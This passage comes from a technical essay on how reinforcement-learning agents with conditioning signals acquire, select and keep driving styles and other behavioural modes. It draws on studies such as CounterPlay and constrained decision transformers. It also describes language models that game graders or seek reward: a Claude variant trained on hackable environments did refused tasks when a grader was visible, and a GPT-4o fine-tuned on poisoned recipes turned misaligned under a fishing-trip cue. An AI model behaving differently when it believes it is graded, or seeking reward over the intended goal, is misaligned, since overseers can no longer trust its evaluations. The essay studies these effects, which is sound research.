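| Waymo scenes, as in training | 99.41% | 99.29% |
| nuPlan, new to both | 99.12% | 97.97% |
| Argoverse 2, new to both | 82.39% | 78.03% |

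It did not clearly make the neutral mode safer, since the collision rate on the Waymo scenes rose from 1.92% to 2.25%. Marvi and colleagues attribute the extra collisions to active but failed attempts to reach the goal. These collision rates must use a different base from the shares in the table, because a car that reaches its goal without a collision cannot also count as a collision.

The gain disappeared when the network was trained with the probing reward but without the number that specifies its role. The success rate on the Waymo scenes fell to 99.18%, below that of ordinary self-play, so the network needs a signal to separate the two ways of driving. In three example scenes, a single trained network avoided a collision when the number was 0 and collided when it was 0.5.

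The probing mode may have changed the neutral mode in two ways, which the experiment cannot separate. The neutral cars practised in harder traffic, and they shared weights with the cars trained to probe. Harder traffic is probably enough to explain the result, since practice against varied opponents also helped AlphaStar.

Making driving styles adjustable can lower the success rate. Marvi and colleagues also trained a network with three reward weights as inputs, as in Gigaflow, and its success rate was only 94.70%. They call the drop a "diversity tax". But Gigaflow's training run was more than 600 times as long, so the drop may shrink with more training.

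### CounterPlay

*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether the settings are independent. The researchers started with a network trained for 100 billion steps with Distelzweig and colleagues' recipe. They tested it on 1,000 hard scenes, each run in eight kinds of traffic. Its main fault under the normal setting was indecision. In 23% of the trials, it waited for a gap or sat in a deadlock until time ran out.

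CounterPlay, their method for repairing such failures, looks for a solution in the network's other styles:

1. During self-play, the program stores the state of the simulation every five decisions.
2. When a car fails, the program goes back to an earlier state. It uses the network's own value estimates and picks the last stored state whose value is at least halfway between the recent peak and the value at failure. If the estimate fell from 0.8 to 0.2, that is the last state with a value of 0.5 or more.
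3. From there, the network retries the task under five settings, from cautious to aggressive.
4. The program accepts a retry only if the car arrives safely and no other vehicle has a new or earlier accident. The retry must then succeed again with fresh randomness.
5. The network learns to drive that way under the normal setting.

If $z^*$ is the setting that worked, the last step minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s, z^*)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s, z_{\text{normal}})\bigr)$$

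which carries behaviour from one mode over to the input that normally selects another.

The extra training, equal to 1% of the original run, raised the score under the normal setting from 58.5 to 66.6. The same amount of ordinary self-play raised it only to 58.7. CounterPlay completed 46% of the trials that had timed out, compared with 5% for ordinary self-play. When the retries kept the style of the failed attempt, the score reached only 59.8. The network could therefore already produce many of the solutions before the extra training, but under driving styles it had not been given in those scenes.

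Wei and colleagues also trained two control networks with no search for failures and no filter. Under the normal setting, one learned to imitate the original network's aggressive behaviour and the other its cautious behaviour. Both continued ordinary self-play across the full range of settings during this training. The researchers tested every network under the normal setting, the aggressive setting and a point halfway between them. A trial scores zero if the car misses its goal, leaves the road or causes a collision, and otherwise earns up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping. The collision columns give the percentage of trials in which the car caused a collision.

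| Further training | Normal: score | Normal: collisions | Halfway: score | Halfway: collisions | Aggressive: score | Aggressive: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 3.75 | 64.2 | 4.03 | 69.9 | 4.38 |
| Ordinary self-play | 58.7 | 2.17 | 64.7 | 2.75 | 69.5 | 3.12 |
| Imitating aggressive | 65.4 | 4.46 | 70.1 | 4.62 | 66.2 | 5.08 |
| Imitating cautious | 61.2 | 1.86 | 65.8 | 1.90 | 68.9 | 2.20 |
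| CounterPlay | 66.6 | 2.57 | 73.6 | 1.79 | 73.6 | 1.92 |

The second row is the fair baseline, because more self-play reduces collisions by itself. Compared with that row, imitating aggressive driving under the normal setting raised collisions by 2.3 percentage points under the normal setting, 1.9 at the halfway point and 2.0 under the aggressive setting. Imitating cautious driving lowered them by 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9 points, respectively. Training under the normal setting therefore also changed collision rates under the other two. Each row averages only three training runs, so the smaller changes from cautious imitation are less certain. Wei and colleagues did not report results under the cautious setting.

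The effect hardly fades as the settings get further from the normal one. It should fade if the network had only generalised between similar inputs, so the imitation seems to have changed something that all the tested settings share. This happened even though self-play under the other settings kept training the network towards those settings' own rewards.

The training also lowered the aggressive setting's score from 69.5 to 66.2 and raised its collision rate from 3.1% to 5.1%, although none of the imitation took place under that setting. In the notation of the five conditions, $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ changed for values of $z$ that the imitation never used. Pure selection would have left the aggressive setting unchanged, because it would only have reconnected the normal input to the existing aggressive mode. The copy was also imperfect, since the normal setting acquired the original aggressive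 mode's full collision rate but only about 60% of its advantage in score.

### Whether "aggressive" is a trait

These networks have a repertoire and a conditioning signal, and the signal stays fixed for a whole episode. Coherence is harder to judge. Before any further training, the halfway setting scored 64.2, exactly midway between the normal and aggressive scores, which suggests that driving style changes gradually with the setting rather than falling into a few stable regions. But this score is an average over thousands of trials, so it could hide sharp switches in style if they happened at different settings in different scenes. The tests also don't follow one driver across scenes, so they don't show whether a car that pushes in at a junction also pushes in on a motorway.

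In the controls, the same driving habits spread from one setting to others. This is closer to the spread of habits between prompts that Zhao and colleagues measured than to emergent misalignment, which spreads from one behaviour to others. The controls cannot show whether traits are correlated, because imitating aggressive driving teaches the whole style at once, including collisions.

CounterPlay's own results are a little more informative, but they are only mild evidence that boldness and recklessness are separate. Its filter accepts retries in which a car pushes into a gap and rejects those in which it causes an accident. If the network treated pushing in as a sign of general recklessness, collisions should have risen under every setting. Compared with ordinary self-play, they rose by 0.4 points under the normal setting and fell by 1.0 and 1.2 under the other two. But the accepted retries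 were also examples of careful driving, so a network that initially linked boldness to recklessness could have learned from them not to.

A stronger reason to doubt that "aggressive" is a trait is that Gigaflow and the networks modelled on it draw each weight independently. A low red-light weight therefore carries no information about the collision weight, whereas in human drivers, disregard for red lights and disregard for collisions presumably go together. If an aggressive driver is one whose weights for collisions, road edges, comfort, lane direction and lane centring all lie in the lowest fifth of their ranges, only one driver in 3,125 would qualify ($0.2^5 = 0.00032$).

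Some behaviours will still be correlated. A low comfort weight permits both hard braking and sharp turns, and a car that drives faster has less time to avoid others. The cautious setting's extra collisions are another example, though its name suggests the opposite. These correlations come from the reward terms and from how traffic works, so "aggressive" refers to a choice of weights and its consequences in traffic.

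A designer could try to create the missing trait by sampling the weights jointly, so that cars with a low weight on obeying red lights usually have a low weight on avoiding collisions too. To test this, the designer could fine-tune a network trained on these cars and an ordinary one to run red lights on empty roads, with the inputs held fixed, and then measure how much room each leaves other cars. If training on correlated drivers can produce something like a persona, the first network should start to crowd other cars more than the second.

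## Whether fine-tuning selects among an agent's modes

When Wei and colleagues trained CounterPlay's control networks under one driving setting, the networks also drove differently under other settings. Selection alone would not have caused that. Further training can select an existing mode, alter one, or create one that the network could not produce before, and a single training run may do all three.

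### Choosing, altering and building

In the notation of the five conditions, choosing a mode changes the weights $P(z)$, altering one changes $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ for some signal $z$, and building one adds a behaviour that no value of $z$ produced before. The fine-tuned agent may do equally well on its new task in all three cases, so we can't tell from its score on that task which change occurred.

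The most direct way to check whether fine-tuning selected an existing mode is to search a saved copy of the original network for a signal that produces the new behaviour. If one exists, training did not have to build that behaviour. Researchers can also give the fine-tuned network its old signals. If the vector for "walk backwards" still makes the robot walk backwards, that mode survived. Another check is to test the network on tasks it was not fine-tuned on. If training only changed the balance among the original modes, researchers can use those modes to predict which other habits should change. Fast learning is the weakest evidence of selection, because a network with good general skills can also learn something new quickly.

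The Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, separates choosing from altering. *PRICE-RL*, an algorithm for designing biological sequences, uses it to split every training update into one part that reweights variants the policy already supports and another that moves the policy into new regions. For an agent with modes, let $h_z$ be the rate of some behaviour in mode $z$ and let a prime mark values after training. The change in the average rate is

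$$\Delta \bar h = \sum_z \bigl(P'(z) - P(z)\bigr)\,h_z + \sum_z P'(z)\,\bigl(h'_z - h_z\bigr)$$

Suppose a robot spends 90% of its trips in a careful mode that collides 1% of the time and 10% in a reckless mode that collides 21% of the time, for an average of 3%. After training, the shares are 70% and 30%, and the careful mode collides 3% of the time, which raises the average to 8.4%. Of the 5.4-point increase, 4 points come from the new shares and 1.4 from the change in the careful mode. If training reweights modes by Bayes' rule, the 4 points equal the covariance term from the skipped safety check. A mode that training built from nothing has no old rate $h_z$, so identifying one still requires searching the original network.

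### Searching the task vector with the network frozen

If an engineer leaves the network's weights unchanged, fine-tuning cannot alter the agent's existing modes or build new ones. A behavioural foundation model normally uses a formula to compute its task vector from the reward, and the formula can pick a poor vector. If the reward is unrelated to the model's learned features, for example, the vector is all zeros and gives the agent no information about the task. The recordings may also contain few of the rewarded states. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) asked whether trained models already contain better policies than the ones the formula finds.

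Their methods adjust only $z$, which has hundreds of entries, while the policy network has millions of weights. One of them, LoLA, works as follows:

1. Start from the formula's vector, $\mu$, and draw $k$ vectors near it.
2. From the same state, follow each vector's policy for a fixed number of steps, add up the rewards, and add the pretrained network's estimate of what comes later.
3. Move $\mu$ towards the vectors that did better than the others, then repeat.

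If $G_i$ is the total for vector $z_i$, each one contributes

$$\left(G_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} G_j\right)\nabla_\mu \log p_\mu(z_i)$$

to the update. This is the rule that trained the corridor robot, with a whole task vector in place of a single action. LoLA needs a simulator that can return to any chosen state. A second method, ReLA, does without that by learning a small correction to the model's value estimates from practice.

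Sikchi and colleagues tried both methods on four kinds of behavioural foundation model and 64 tasks, 45 of them for a simulated humanoid. Within 20 episodes, LoLA improved the average score by about 10% on the simpler bodies and about 40% on the humanoid, using policies the network already contained. On the simpler bodies, the two methods ended at different vectors with similar scores, so a task does not single out one mode.

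This is selection in the strict sense, since every $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ stays the same and the old vectors therefore work exactly as before. It shows that the network already had policies its users didn't know about, but not that training its weights would find the same ones.

Asadulaev and colleagues search for a better vector without any further practice. They use the pretrained networks $F$ and $B$ to estimate how much more often a policy would take a recorded action in its state than the recordings do:

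$$w_z(s, a) \approx (1 - \gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(s_0, a_0, z)\right]^\top B(s, a)$$

where the average is over starting points. Weighting the recorded rewards by $w_z$ then estimates the policy's return. Suppose the recordings spend half their time in each of two states, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the policy would spend 80% of its time in the first. The weights are 1.6 and 0.4, and the estimate is $0.5 \times 1.6 = 0.8$. The search also penalises extreme weights and vectors far from the starting one. It therefore favours behaviour that the recordings support, and may pass over a good mode that they barely cover.

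### Agents that infer their task

In these searches an outside program finds the vector. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to do something similar itself. The agent practises many tasks without being told which one it faces, and its network receives the history of its attempts so far. If $c$ is the task and $\tau$ the history, an ideal agent would keep track of

$$P(c \mid \tau) \propto P(c) \prod_t P(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t, c)$$

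Suppose the corridor's charger is equally likely to be at either end. If a robot reaches square 5 and finds no charger, the charger must be on square 1, and the robot goes straight there in the next episode with no change to its weights. Similarly, a conversation can shift a language model from one persona to another without any training.

This only partly resembles a posterior over personas, because the robot has learned about the corridor, not about what kind of robot it is. The best behaviour under uncertainty may also not belong to any of the modes. Suppose a sign in a side passage shows where the charger is. A robot that already knew where the charger was would never go to read the sign, so neither "go left" nor "go right" includes the detour, and no mixture of the two does either. An uncertain robot should take the detour if it is short enough, and meta-training can teach it to.

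*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of inference with behavioural foundation models. It builds on OptiBFM, an earlier method that keeps a belief about the right task vector and updates it as the agent receives rewards. If two states have the features $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, a reward of 1 in the first state determines the vector's first entry, but the second remains unknown until the agent visits the other state.

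The comparison used a grid of 81 cells, each with its own reward, and the program could also shuffle the cells. The behavioural foundation model adapted to new rewards while the layout stayed fixed, but it failed when its training included several layouts. The meta-trained agent adapted to new layouts and new rewards, provided it had trained on many of both. Adding a network that infers the layout from recent experience restored much of the behavioural foundation model's ability to adapt.

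A network that cannot tell its situations apart averages its actions over them, so separate modes need a signal, or enough evidence for the network to infer one. When Grigsby and colleagues varied wind and gravity while training a version of BFM-Zero's humanoid, its error in following recorded motions rose from 117.2 to 132.7. Inferring the conditions reduced the error to 121.5. Under conditions outside the training range, the varied training did help, cutting the error from 194.7 to 151.6, and inference cut it further to 145.9. Marvi and colleagues' driving network had a similar problem without the number that indicated whether to probe.

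Grigsby and colleagues' final method, MetaBFM, trains jointly on ordinary rewards and the behavioural foundation model's objectives. It matches the meta-trained agent on familiar kinds of reward and generalises to rewards outside its training set.

### Forgetting

Sikchi and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole policy network, starting from the same policy as the vector search. Scores initially fell much further than when they adjusted only $z$. On the humanoid, they found that agents "completely unlearn in a few steps" and do not recover quickly.

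This fits the persona account poorly. On that account, a little training should move an agent from one competent mode to another, as training on insecure code did to GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but the humanoid lost its competence at the task during training. The training method may be the cause. Most of these runs learned a new value estimate from scratch, and early errors in that estimate lead to bad policy updates. Reusing the pretrained estimate helped the policy recover faster on the simpler bodies, so gentler training might have preserved more of the humanoid's competence.

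These scores also cover only the task being trained. Forgetting usually means that learning a new task damages performance on an old one, and measuring that damage would require giving the network its old task vectors again. Because the modes all share weights, most have probably gotten worse, though perhaps not equally.

The loss of safety training might also explain part of emergent misalignment in language models, but not all of it, because models without such training show the effect too. Zhang and colleagues compared the harmlessness of their fine-tuned models with that of the corresponding base models, question by question. The correlation averaged about 0.3 in the two larger question sets, so the fine-tuned models partly resemble the base models but have not simply reverted to them.

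### How common a behaviour is before training

Reward training reinforces actions the agent already takes at least occasionally. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using small language models that had never seen human text. They trained the models from scratch to predict the games of an ideal Bayesian player in a puzzle world, so they knew both the exact prior and the right answer. After pretraining, the models hedged between an old rule and new evidence, as the player had. Reinforcement learning then made them decide firmly in whichever direction the reward favoured. That looks like selection, since the models already took both kinds of action.

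When the right action was rare, each run learned it either everywhere or not at all. The researchers could predict which runs would succeed by counting the groups of attempts in which the action should win at least once. If it wins with probability $p$ per attempt, and training uses $N$ groups of $n$ attempts, the expected count is

$$N\left[1 - (1 - p)^n\right]$$

About 35 such groups gave even odds. With $p = 0.0001$ and 16 attempts per group, getting 35 of them takes about 22,000 groups in total. The rule held for groups of 4 to 256 attempts and for models with 1.3 million to 85 million parameters, although changes to the training recipe moved the threshold.

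Learning an action "everywhere" is a broad change in a sense, and it happened without human text. But it is the same kind of action across many problems. Trait correlation would require a second behaviour to change with it.

Larger language models show a similar dependence on the starting rate. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows the replicator equation from population genetics. In its simplest form, a behaviour with share $p$ and a constant advantage $a$ under the reward spreads according to

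$$\frac{dp}{dt} = a\,p\,(1 - p)$$

so its log-odds rise at the constant rate $a$. A behaviour that starts at 1% reaches one half after a time of $4.6/a$, and one that starts at 0.01% takes twice as long. The report's equation for the reward itself, with one constant fitted to a single run, predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. Redwood Research likewise treats reinforcement learning as selection among patterns of thought, in what it calls the behavioral selection model, and compares the role of their starting probabilities to that of priors in Bayesian updating.

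Selection of this kind narrows what an agent does by default. *MS-TTRL* (2026) reports a common sign of this in language models: reinforcement learning can raise the chance that a single answer is right while lowering the chance that at least one of many answers is right. It gives the usual explanation, that probability has concentrated on fewer ways of solving the problem. Modes with their own signals are safer from this, because a goal-conditioned robot's "go left" behaviour doesn't compete with its "go right" behaviour. The two do compete if someone fine-tunes the robot with the signal fixed or missing.

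### Goal misgeneralization

Sometimes the training rewards cannot distinguish between two goals. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall the standard example. A game-playing agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, an error that researchers call goal misgeneralization. In Bayesian terms,

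$$\frac{P(\text{coin} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{coin})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{right})}$$

and the last fraction is 1, because either goal leads to the same successful play. The prior decides. For a from-scratch agent that prior is mostly a matter of which rule its network learns more easily, and "run right" is easier than recognising a coin.

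It is unclear whether the agent contains a coin-seeking mode that training failed to select. The data could have taught such a mode, but the network may not have learned it. If someone moved the coin and the agent quickly learned to seek it, that wouldn't prove the mode was already there, because the agent can already run and jump.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) tracks an agent that adopts several such rules in turn. The agent has to find cheese in a grid. The cheese is in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and is equally likely to be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moves up and left with equal probability. Later it heads for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it can, and finally it goes directly to the cheese. Its regret, the gap between its return and the best possible return, falls in steps,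 while a measure of the policy's complexity rises in steps.

The agent learned the simpler corner rule first, then abandoned it because it did not earn the full reward in episodes where the cheese was elsewhere. If the cheese had always been in the corner, this second rule would have earned the full reward, and training would not have favored the third. This looks more like creating new policies than selecting among existing ones, because each policy replaced the previous one in the same network. The corner rule may still be recoverable, but learning several policies in succession does not show that the agent kept them all available.

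An agent's starting point can also determine which of several similarly difficult rules it learns. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a strategy that the agent favours early in training collects more reward, so the agent uses it even more. Two agents trained on the same task could therefore settle on different strategies only because their initial weights differed.

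### Varied training and the number of modes

Training on many tasks might separate a good strategy from a lucky shortcut when a single task cannot. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework measures the separate training pressures on a trait. It predicts that, with the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

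An earlier toy model shows why variety could have this effect. *Physics of RL* divides a language model's attempts into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. Its average reward in environment $x$ is

$$p_x S_x + (1 - p_x) L_x$$

where $p_x$ is the chance of reward-seeking, $S_x$ the average reward with it and $L_x$ the average without it. While $S_x$ is larger than $L_x$, training raises $p_x$. But training also improves the local skill $L_x$, which can close the gap before reward-seeking becomes common.

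Training on more environments favors the strategy that transfers better between them. Suppose 10,000 attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments. A skill that is useful in only one environment gets 100 attempts' worth of practice, while a strategy that transfers perfectly benefits from all 10,000. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to prevail. On a log-log plot of its initial frequency against the number of environments, the boundary between where it prevails and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line.

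The model makes strong assumptions: every attempt falls into one of two classes, transfer between environments adds linearly, and local habits don't improve the skill of reward-seeking. Its author warns against taking the details too seriously. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well and is unrelated to seeking reward, so the argument applies to general strategies of any kind, including harmless ones.

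The evidence for reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues used synthetic documents to teach versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader favored one behavior and another authority favored a different one. Versions from later in the reinforcement learning run more often chose the behavior the grader favored. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

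For an agent with a conditioning signal, following the signal works everywhere. A goal-conditioned robot that learns this strategy can produce thousands of behaviours with one way of deciding among actions. If the prediction extends to such agents, varied training should give them more behaviours but fewer separate dispositions. That would weaken the analogy with personas, which differ in how they pursue a goal as well as in which goal they pursue. An agent would keep several dispositions only if training favoured them, as varied reward weights do in Gigaflow. This is an extrapolation, because neither the framework's headline prediction nor the toy model is about conditioned agents.

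### A test with correlated and uncorrelated traits

The studies of emergent misalignment by Betley, Wang, Schreiber and Goldstein, Costa and Vicente, Nadaf, and Zhang and their colleagues all used language models rather than agents trained from scratch, although a test in such agents may exist elsewhere. The nearest evidence, from CounterPlay, concerns the same driving style under several settings. A proper test would fine-tune an agent on one trait and measure a different one.

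Simulated drivers would suit it. Suppose designers sample the reward weights jointly, as suggested for Gigaflow, so that each driver is careful or reckless about red lights and, separately, about the distance to other cars. Drivers who are reckless about lights run 40% of red lights, and drivers who are reckless about distance crowd other cars in 40% of encounters. For careful drivers, each rate is 2%. In every population, 10% of drivers are reckless about lights and 10% about distance, so the populations differ only in how many drivers are reckless about both.

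| | Correlated | Uncorrelated | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless about both | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| Reckless about lights only | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| Reckless about distance only | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| Careful about both | 88% | 81% | 80% |
| Crowding before fine-tuning | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Crowding after one red-light violation | 23.2% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| Crowding after many violations | 32.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |

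The last three rows use the Bayesian calculation from the skipped safety check to forecast what an ideal learner would do. No one has run the experiment yet. A real network might change less, but the order of the three populations should be the same. The opposed population is the strongest test, because general damage would not explain why a car taught to run red lights became more considerate.

A network that receives both reward weights as inputs never has to infer one trait from the other, although it may merge them if its training includes few mixed drivers. The designers should therefore train a second network, from random weights, to predict the recorded actions of all the drivers without labels. It would have to infer the kind of driver from the driver's history, much as a language model has to infer who is writing. It would not strictly be a from-scratch agent, because it would learn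 by prediction, but it would be trained on no human text. The models in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle world suggest that quite small networks might be enough.

The designers would then fine-tune both networks to run red lights on empty roads and measure crowding on busy roads without lights, so that traffic itself could not link the two behaviors. They would need a control with the same amount of training on lawful driving, because even the most upvoted chemistry answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, made Zhang and colleagues' models somewhat misaligned. A second control could teach extra caution at lights, just as Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues train beneficial traits such as truthfulness in language models and look for improvement elsewhere. In the correlated population, one example of stopping at a light should lower crowding from 5.8% to 4.7%.

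The tests should include roads that resemble the fine-tuning ones, because a new habit can appear only when a particular cue is present. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on flawed environments that rewarded cheating. It behaved as well as the ordinary model on tasks unrelated to hacking or grading, but it became willing to do things it otherwise refused when a prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

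To test whether fine-tuning had selected a mode, the designers would give the original unlabelled network a few minutes of a driver running red lights and let it continue. If fine-tuning only moved weight among drivers the network could already imitate, the fine-tuned network should drive much like the original does after that prompt. It should also still continue a careful driver's history carefully, given enough of that history. If crowding rises by the same amount in all three populations, shared weights or general damage would be the better explanation. If crowding rises only in the correlated population and falls in the opposed one, that would show that narrow training can cause a broad shift without human text, in a network whose designers chose which traits went together.

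## Unsafe modes that remain in conditioned agents

A decision transformer that drives carefully on request has often learned to drive recklessly as well, because its loss gives the action before a crash the same weight as the action before a safe arrival. If a reckless driver always accelerates at an amber light and the network gives that action a probability of 1%, the loss is $-\ln 0.01$, or about 4.6. Raising the probability to 99% cuts the loss to about 0.01. Training therefore teaches the network to imitate the reckless driver accurately whenever the inputs reveal who is driving. A request for careful driving makes reckless driving rare but does not remove it from the network's parameters.

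### A thousand recorded trips

Suppose the recordings contain 900 safe trips and 100 unsafe ones, and each trip has a count of incidents such as collisions and near misses. The count is low for 95% of the safe trips and for 5% of the unsafe ones, whose drivers were lucky.

| | Low cost | High cost | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Unsafe | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Share unsafe | 0.6% | 68% | 10% |

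An ideal network conditioned on low cost drives unsafely on 5 of every 860 trips. If the user requests a high cost, the same network drives unsafely on 95 of every 140. With no request, it drives unsafely on 10% of trips, as in the recordings. More data of the same kind would not remove the five unsafe trips at low cost, because they reflect recorded trips that were unsafe but had a low cost by luck, and conditioning on low cost does not separate luck from skill.

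A network that cloned only the 860 low-cost trips would also drive unsafely 0.6% of the time. Tests that always request a low cost could not distinguish it from the conditioned network, but no setting would make the clone drive unsafely 68% of the time. Good behaviour under the intended request is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no unsafe mode. (A forward-backward agent can pursue the opposite of a reward even without recordings of anyone doing so, but a decision transformer's unsafe modes come from its data.)

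### Requesting a reward and a cost

The constrained decision transformer turns this example into a working method. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gave the network two targets, for instance 80 points of reward and at most 10 units of cost. After each step, the program subtracts the reward from the first target and the cost from the second. The loss covers every recorded episode, including the costly ones:

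$$L = -\sum_t \left[\log \pi(a_t \mid \hat R_{\le t}, \hat C_{\le t}, s_{\le t}, a_{<t}) + \lambda H_t\right]$$

Here $\hat R$ and $\hat C$ are the remaining reward and cost, and $H_t$ is the entropy of the predicted actions, which measures how spread out they are. The weight $\lambda$ discourages the network from becoming too certain.

The reward and cost targets can conflict. If the best recorded episode with a cost of at most 10 earned 60 points, a request for 80 points at that cost is impossible, and the network might meet either the reward target or the cost limit. Liu and colleagues therefore add a copy of the 60-point episode to the data and label it with the impossible request. The network learns to give up reward rather than exceed the cost limit.

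The tests used simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots that had to run or circle within boundaries. The recordings came from an agent that trained under gradually looser cost limits, so they covered a wide range of costs. In the table, 100 is the best recorded reward, and a cost above 1 breaks the limit.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained decision transformer | 83.0 | 0.72 |
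| The same without the relabelled copies | 85.0 | 1.54 |
| Decision transformer with a cost target added | 86.4 | 4.42 |
| Cloning only the safe episodes | 71.0 | 0.39 |

An ordinary decision transformer with an added cost target still exceeded the limit on all five tasks. Cloning the safe episodes was the safest method but reduced reward by 12 points.

Liu and colleagues then held the target reward fixed and varied the cost budget. The actual cost rose with the budget but stayed below it, and levelled off once the budget exceeded the highest cost in the recordings. At such high budgets, the cost of a simpler cloned network that also received the budget as an input rose sharply on one task, and its reward fell on the others. The method's main attraction is this control over risk without retraining, which also shows that one network has kept the higher-cost behaviour along with the cautious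 kind. *CORMA* (2026), which deals with several constraints at once, describes the method as the traditional approach.

### When the actual cost misses the target

Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) found in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the cost target is less dependable than those results suggest. Depending on the task, a constrained decision transformer's actual cost could exceed the target, fall far below it, or do both at different settings. With a target of 20, the cost was too high on two of nine tasks, and it reached 2.23 times the target on one in which a four-legged robot runs in a circle. On three other tasks, the cost was about an eighth of the target or less, so the robots may have been more cautious than necessary.

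Their first theorem describes the gap. If $z$ is the pair of targets and $J(z)$ the average reward and cost that the agent actually gets, then approximately

$$J(z) - z \approx \frac{H^2}{\sqrt{n}}\,F(z) + \varepsilon(z)$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of recorded episodes, $F$ a smooth random function and $\varepsilon$ a small bias. Four times as many recordings would halve the first term. The theorem assumes a nearly predictable environment and targets that the data cover. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise analyses the gap in terms of how well the data cover reward and cost together. A set of recordings may include many profitable episodes and many safe ones, but none that are both.

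*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to the network treating both the reward target and the cost budget as values to aim for. The agent only needs to keep its cost within the budget, so with a budget of 10 it has no reason to prefer a cost of 9 to a cost of 3. The paper's method treats all episodes within the budget alike, and it meets the safety constraints on 35 of 38 tasks.

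Wachi and colleagues leave the trained network alone and search for better targets:

1. Start from a pair of targets known to be safe.
2. Run the agent and measure its actual reward and cost.
3. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a smooth function and how uncertain each prediction is.
4. Try a new pair only if even a pessimistic estimate of its cost is within the budget, and repeat.

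Suppose the budget is 20 and the pessimistic estimate for one pair is 14. If the cost can change by at most 2 for each unit of distance between pairs, every pair within 3 units is also safe to try. The paper's second theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1 - \Delta$, every pair the search tries keeps the expected cost within the budget. The user chooses $\Delta$, and a value of 0.05 gives 95% confidence.

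The search met the limit on all nine tasks. On the circling task, it cut the cost from 2.23 to 0.77 times the budget, while the reward fell from 0.47 to 0.41. For a one-legged hopping robot that had been too cautious, it raised the reward from 0.68 to 0.83. Wachi and colleagues warn that a few unsafe deployments may still occur, because the statistical model can be wrong. The guarantee also applies to the average cost, not to each trip. If 99 trips have a cost of 10 each and one has a cost of 1,000, the average is 19.9, which is within a budget of 20.

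### Ways back to an unsafe mode

Conditioning an agent on a better target does not change its weights, so the behaviour that the target avoids can return. Re-elicitation is the return of a behaviour that training or conditioning had made rare, and it does not require a sophisticated attack.

The simplest way is to ask for something else. *CtRL-Sim* (2024) describes simulated drivers whose network predicts both the likely returns $G$ and the actions that go with each return. The program then tilts the predicted returns:

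$$\tilde p(G \mid s) \propto p(G \mid s)\,e^{\kappa G}$$

A positive $\kappa$ gives better driving than the average in the data, and a negative $\kappa$ gives worse driving. If low-cost trips among the thousand return 0 and high-cost trips return −1, setting $\kappa$ to −2 multiplies the weight of the high-cost trips by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and raises the unsafe share from 10% to 37%.

A user can also get unsafe behaviour by mistake. An engineer might enter a cost budget for a whole day where the network takes one for a single trip. Setting the reward target too high can have the same effect. When Liu and colleagues left out the relabelled copies and kept raising the target reward, the actual reward stopped rising, but the cost kept rising until it exceeded the limit. A user could make this mistake by asking for the best possible performance without knowing what the data contain.

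A low-cost request makes the reckless mode unlikely but doesn't rule it out, so an unusual history can outweigh the request. Suppose reckless drivers tailgate 50% of the time and safe drivers 2%, independently at each moment. After a low-cost request, the odds of unsafe to safe driving are 5 to 855. One moment of tailgating in the history multiplies these odds by 25, which raises the probability of unsafe driving to 13%, and a second raises it to 79%. Such a history could arise when a person hands over the controls mid-trip. The agent could also produce it alone, since a constrained decision transformer samples its actions at random and then receives them as input as part of its history.

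None of the agent studies described here tested this directly, but language models behave in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when one question mentioned boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

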